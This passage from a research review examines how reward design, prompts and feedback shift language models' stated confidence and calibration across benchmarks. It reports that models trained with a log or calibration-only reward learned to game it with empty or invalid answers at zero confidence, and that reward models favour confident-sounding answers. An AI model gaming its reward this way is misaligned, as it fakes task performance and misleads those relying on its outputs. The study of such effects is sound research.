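The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so reporting the true probability always gives the highest expected score. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.36 if it reports 0.6, 0.27 if it reports 0.9, and 0.20 if it reports 1. Reporting the true probability gives an expected score of $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the score also rewards giving the answer most likely to be right.

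That second property can fail with other penalties. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a toy guessing game, a model trained with this penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. This didn't happen on real questions, where accuracy stayed close to normal.

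### Training on one subject, testing on others

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. They also trained it on 15,000 problems from Big-Math and tested it on five non-mathematical sets, and repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. These are the averages on the untrained sets:

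| Model and training data | Reward | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Upper limit on mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 100 |
| | With Brier penalty | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | Correctness | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 100 |
| | With Brier penalty | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 76 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness | 50.8 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 99 |
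| | With Brier penalty | 49.3 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 69 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Correctness | 65.5 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 95 |
| | With Brier penalty | 65.6 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 83 |

The first row gives a limit, but that model did state confidence close to 100% on nearly everything, including the datasets it wasn't trained on. With the Brier penalty, average confidence can't have been above 77%, so changing the reward on HotpotQA changed confidence on other subjects by more than 20 points. Accuracy was similar with either reward, so the change in confidence can't simply reflect a change in ability.

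This is good evidence that training can change average confidence across benchmarks. But discrimination also improved in all four comparisons, so training did more than shift a threshold. The correction only partly transferred, since the first Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 elsewhere. Averages over several benchmarks also can't show whether confidence shifted equally on each.

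The Brier-trained models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a figure, and the others didn't, which complicates the comparison. When Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the correctness-only model, its ECE on the datasets not used in training fell from 0.46 to 0.39. Removing the analysis from the Brier-trained model raised its ECE from 0.21 to 0.26, so most of the difference between the two models came from the reward.

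When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for calibration, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy and ECE were both 0.00 on HotpotQA, its training dataset, and on the six datasets it was not trained on, so its average confidence must have been zero on all of them. This reward is useless for training a model, but it produced the most complete transfer in the paper and shows how far a policy learned on one dataset can spread.

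They also trained a model that could earn 0.5 by abstaining. When a later prompt required it to answer and give its confidence, its ECE on the untrained sets was 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model. Its average confidence can't have exceeded 89%. The lower ECE is some evidence that rewards for answering affect the confidence a model later gives, which Moran and Whiting's argument depends on. The effect was much smaller than that of the Brier penalty, probably because learning when to abstain teaches a model only whether its chance of being correct is above or below 50%.

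### Uneven gains from a small training set

Far less training can be enough. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained three models on just 2,000 HotpotQA questions. At the point where a model states its confidence, it assigns a probability $q_i$ to each whole percentage $i$ from 0 to 100. ConfTuner minimises the average Brier penalty over these:

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(z-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

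The lowest expected loss comes from putting all the probability on the percentage closest to the model's true chance of being right. These are the ECEs on four untrained sets, before and after training:

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.21 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.17 |
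| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.27 |

For Llama, calibration improved a great deal on trivia and hardly at all on StrategyQA. Confidence may still have shifted equally on both, because lowering confidence improves calibration only to the extent that the model was overconfident to begin with. The discrimination results are more informative, because a pure threshold shift would have left AUROC unchanged. AUROC rose in all 12 combinations of model and test set, but the gains ranged from almost nothing for Ministral on StrategyQA (0.513 to 0.515) to a large improvement for the same model on TriviaQA (0.508 to 0.739).

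Li and colleagues also tested whether training on percentages carried over to words. When the models had to choose between high, medium and low confidence, the average AUROC over five sets, including HotpotQA, was 0.65 for Llama, 0.63 for Qwen and 0.66 for Ministral. Without the training, it was between 0.52 and 0.57. This is better transfer between formats than Mazzaccara and colleagues achieved by amplifying uncertainty features. But AUROC measures only discrimination, so it can't show whether the trained models said "high" less often.

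In another test, Llama expressed uncertainty in its own words and GPT-4o converted them into a percentage. Training lowered the average ECE from 0.19 to 0.15, but raised it from 0.11 to 0.17 on StrategyQA. Training that improves calibration in one format can therefore worsen it in another on some subjects.

### Lower confidence without better discrimination

Research on reinforcement learning from human feedback shows the clearest shift in average confidence. In this method, a reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and the language model is then trained to get high scores from it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence rating attached and one with a low rating. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the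 answer had been labelled as the worse of a pair.

A bias like that gives a language model a reason to sound confident about everything. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 20,480 general prompts in three ways. Standard training never asked for confidence. A second version asked for it in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, with the biased reward model unchanged. The third also asked for confidence but corrected the reward:

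$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer with the confidence rating removed, $\Delta$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward when the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 when it scores one point below. The bonus is linear in $s$, so the best report is always 0 or 1, whereas the Brier penalty rewards reporting the true probability.

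The upper limits on the models' average confidence, when they answered without written reasoning, are:

| Test set | Standard (%) | Biased reward, asked for confidence (%) | Corrected reward (%) | Probit change, standard to corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.4 | 100.0 | 90.7 | −1.20 |
| SciQ | 97.9 | 100.0 | 93.8 | −0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 93.7 | 99.7 | 81.6 | −0.63 |
| TruthfulQA | 89.0 | 98.8 | 79.4 | −0.41 |
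| Object Counting | 99.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 | −1.45 |
| Professional Knowledge | 91.2 | 99.6 | 81.2 | −0.47 |

With the biased reward, the limit was at least 98.8% on every set, although accuracy ranged from 10% on GSM8K to 90% on SciQ. The AUROCs averaged 0.51, as expected when a model's confidence is near 100% on every question. Correcting the reward lowered the limit on all six sets. It did the same for Mistral-7B, where the corrected limits were 2 to 6 points below those from standard training.

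Discrimination hardly changed. Llama's average AUROC was 0.545 after standard training and 0.542 with the corrected reward, which raised AUROC on four sets and lowered it on two. The corrected reward came much closer than either Brier method to changing only the threshold.

The last column is a rough test of the probit prediction. On four sets the shifts are fairly similar, between −0.41 and −0.63. The other two shifts are much larger, but they start from limits above 99%, where a small error changes the shift a lot. Starting from 99.5% instead of 99.9% would reduce the shift on Object Counting from −1.45 to −0.94. The calculation also treats upper limits on mean stated confidence as if they were yes-rates, so it gives the prediction only weak support. A proper test would need yes-rates well away from 100%.

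### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli accidentally tested the effect of training a model on examples that nearly all express high confidence. The model was Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was near its maximum on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli planned to teach it to state how reliably it could answer, and preregistered this plan before the evaluation. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%.

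Under the plan, training used only the questions for which the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low targets. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the share of near-maximum ratings rose slightly to 98.4%. Under the preregistered rules, the project should have stopped at that point.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions. This raised AUROC on new trivia questions to 0.774 and cut the share of near-maximum ratings to 49.8%. A control with the targets shuffled between questions reached an AUROC of only 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain.

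But the rescued model had learned to give almost every answer a confidence of 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and on 77.1% of those it gave 95%. Discrimination improved a lot, and so did average confidence, which at about 50% matches the model's accuracy. The individual percentages were still badly off, with an ECE of about 0.18, calculated from these figures.

The gain in discrimination carried over only weakly to MMLU, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. MMLU accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to attribute to training on trivia, and Cacioli suggests that a change in answer formatting may be partly responsible. The shuffled control can't establish the cause because it gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 MMLU questions. Cacioli treats the rescue as exploratory.

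Cacioli cites two methods from 2026. Wang and Stengel-Eskin calibrate a model's confidence using wrong alternatives that the model generates itself. Seo and colleagues train a model to base its confidence on the answer it gave.

### Where models learn to state confidence

One possible reason for transfer is that models learn confidence partly from examples unrelated to the question. A model that has learned how confident answers usually sound could apply this to any subject. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for such examples in the public training data of OLMo and Llama models.

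For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the reply. They estimated each text's influence by comparing two gradients. One shows how the model's parameters would need to change to make the training text more likely, and the other shows the same for the model's own reply. Their score is the number of comparisons in which a text about the subject had more influence, divided by the number in which a text about confidence did.

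For OLMo2-13B, the score was between 0.74 and 0.84 on all five test sets, so texts about confidence usually had more influence. For OLMo2-7B, it was between 1.32 and 1.56. The difference between the two models was consistent across benchmarks, as a trait should be, though the score measures where confidence comes from, not how high it is. Further training moved the score in opposite directions in different models, so one method may not affect every model the same way.

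The influence estimates are noisy, though. For OLMo2-13B, the single most influential text usually concerned confidence, but the average influence of the top ten was higher for texts about the subject. Retraining a model without the generic confidence examples would be a stronger test.

### Personas and separate questions

Prompts can also change confidence without any training. The same prompt accompanies every question, so the effect doesn't have to carry over from one benchmark to another. The effect is consistent if the prompt changes confidence by a similar amount on each benchmark.

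In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave personas to three now old models (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) and tested them on science questions at high school, college and expert level. The models were more confident as an "expert" and less confident as a "layman", although their accuracy stayed about the same. Demographic personas also changed confidence in stereotyped ways, as female personas were less confident than others and middle-aged ones were more confident.

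This may be a confidence threshold that moves independently of ability, or the model may simply be playing its role. A model playing a layman might correctly predict that a layman would do badly, then answer the questions with everything it knows. Persona results show that stated confidence is easy to change, but they are weaker evidence of how confident a model is when nobody assigns it a role.

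Xu and colleagues also changed when they asked for confidence. In one condition, the model answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it estimated how many it could answer, and a separate prompt asked for the answers. These are the ECEs with the first method and then the second:

| Model | Average over nine subjects and levels | College biology | Expert physics |
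|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.05 → 0.17 | 0.46 → 0.17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.39 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.32 → 0.21 |

(The averages here come from the figures for each subject, because the paper's summary column appears to swap those of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The paper's claim that the method cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58% compared with an ordinary confidence prompt seems to rest on the swapped figures. The right value is about 43%.)

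The separate question lowered Llama's and Claude's confidence broadly. This improved calibration in expert physics, where Claude's average confidence can't have exceeded 43% with the new method, but worsened it in college biology, where both models were right about 90% of the time. A model that accurate can't be very overconfident on average, so an ECE of 0.17 must come mostly from underconfidence.

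GPT-4o's calibration, by contrast, improved in expert physics without getting worse in college biology, and its confidence followed difficulty more closely. In the other two models, the same prompt change seems to have lowered overall confidence instead, so a single instruction may not correct a whole group of models.

### Learning from failure

A conversation can also include the model's own record of successes and failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding jobs, chosen so that the model could do half of them. Each job paid \$1 for success and cost \$1 for failure, so to maximize average profit, a model should accept a job when its chance of success is above 50%. After each accepted job, they told the model whether it had succeeded.

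Across 512 such series, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and made more money. Many other models changed little, and GPT-4.1's predictions hardly moved. On the ninth job, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Discrimination improved only slightly even in the models that earned more, so most of their extra profit came from accepting fewer jobs.

How much Claude Sonnet 3.5's confidence changed depends on how it is measured. By the fifth job, the model accepted only about half the offers, which is the ideal rate, but its stated chance of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this difference to risk aversion, since a cautious model might turn down a job despite estimating that it will probably succeed.

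Experience without feedback had a different effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of longer software tasks, models estimated their chance of success after each step but weren't told how they were doing. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Apparently these models need to be told when they have failed in order to correct their overconfidence.

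All of these tasks involved code, so the results can't show whether changes in confidence transfer to other subjects. An easy extension would be to show a model its record of failed coding jobs and then ask it trivia questions. If its confidence fell on those too, the record must have affected something more general than its confidence in its coding.

### The missing correlation

None of these studies measured the correlation of base rates across models before and after an intervention. Moran and Whiting measured the correlation but didn't intervene. The training studies intervened on only one to three base models each, too few for a useful correlation.

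Even with enough models, the result would need careful interpretation. Recall the approximation $r=\sigma_g^2/(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2)$, in which $\sigma_g$ is the spread of models' general tendencies and $\sigma_s$ the spread peculiar to each benchmark. If training shifts every model's threshold equally, $r$ stays the same on the probit scale. If it brings the models closer together and halves $\sigma_g$, a correlation of 0.5 falls to

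$$r=\frac{0.25}{0.25+1}=0.2$$

So successful training could make confidence look less like a trait, precisely because it had changed the general part.

Training a random half of the models would avoid this problem. If both variances start at 1 and training lowers the general part by 2 in that half, $\sigma_g^2$ rises from 1 to 2 and $r$ rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If training affects only the benchmark it uses, the extra variation appears only there and $r$ falls. The untrained models would also show how much base rates change when researchers repeat the measurement without training.
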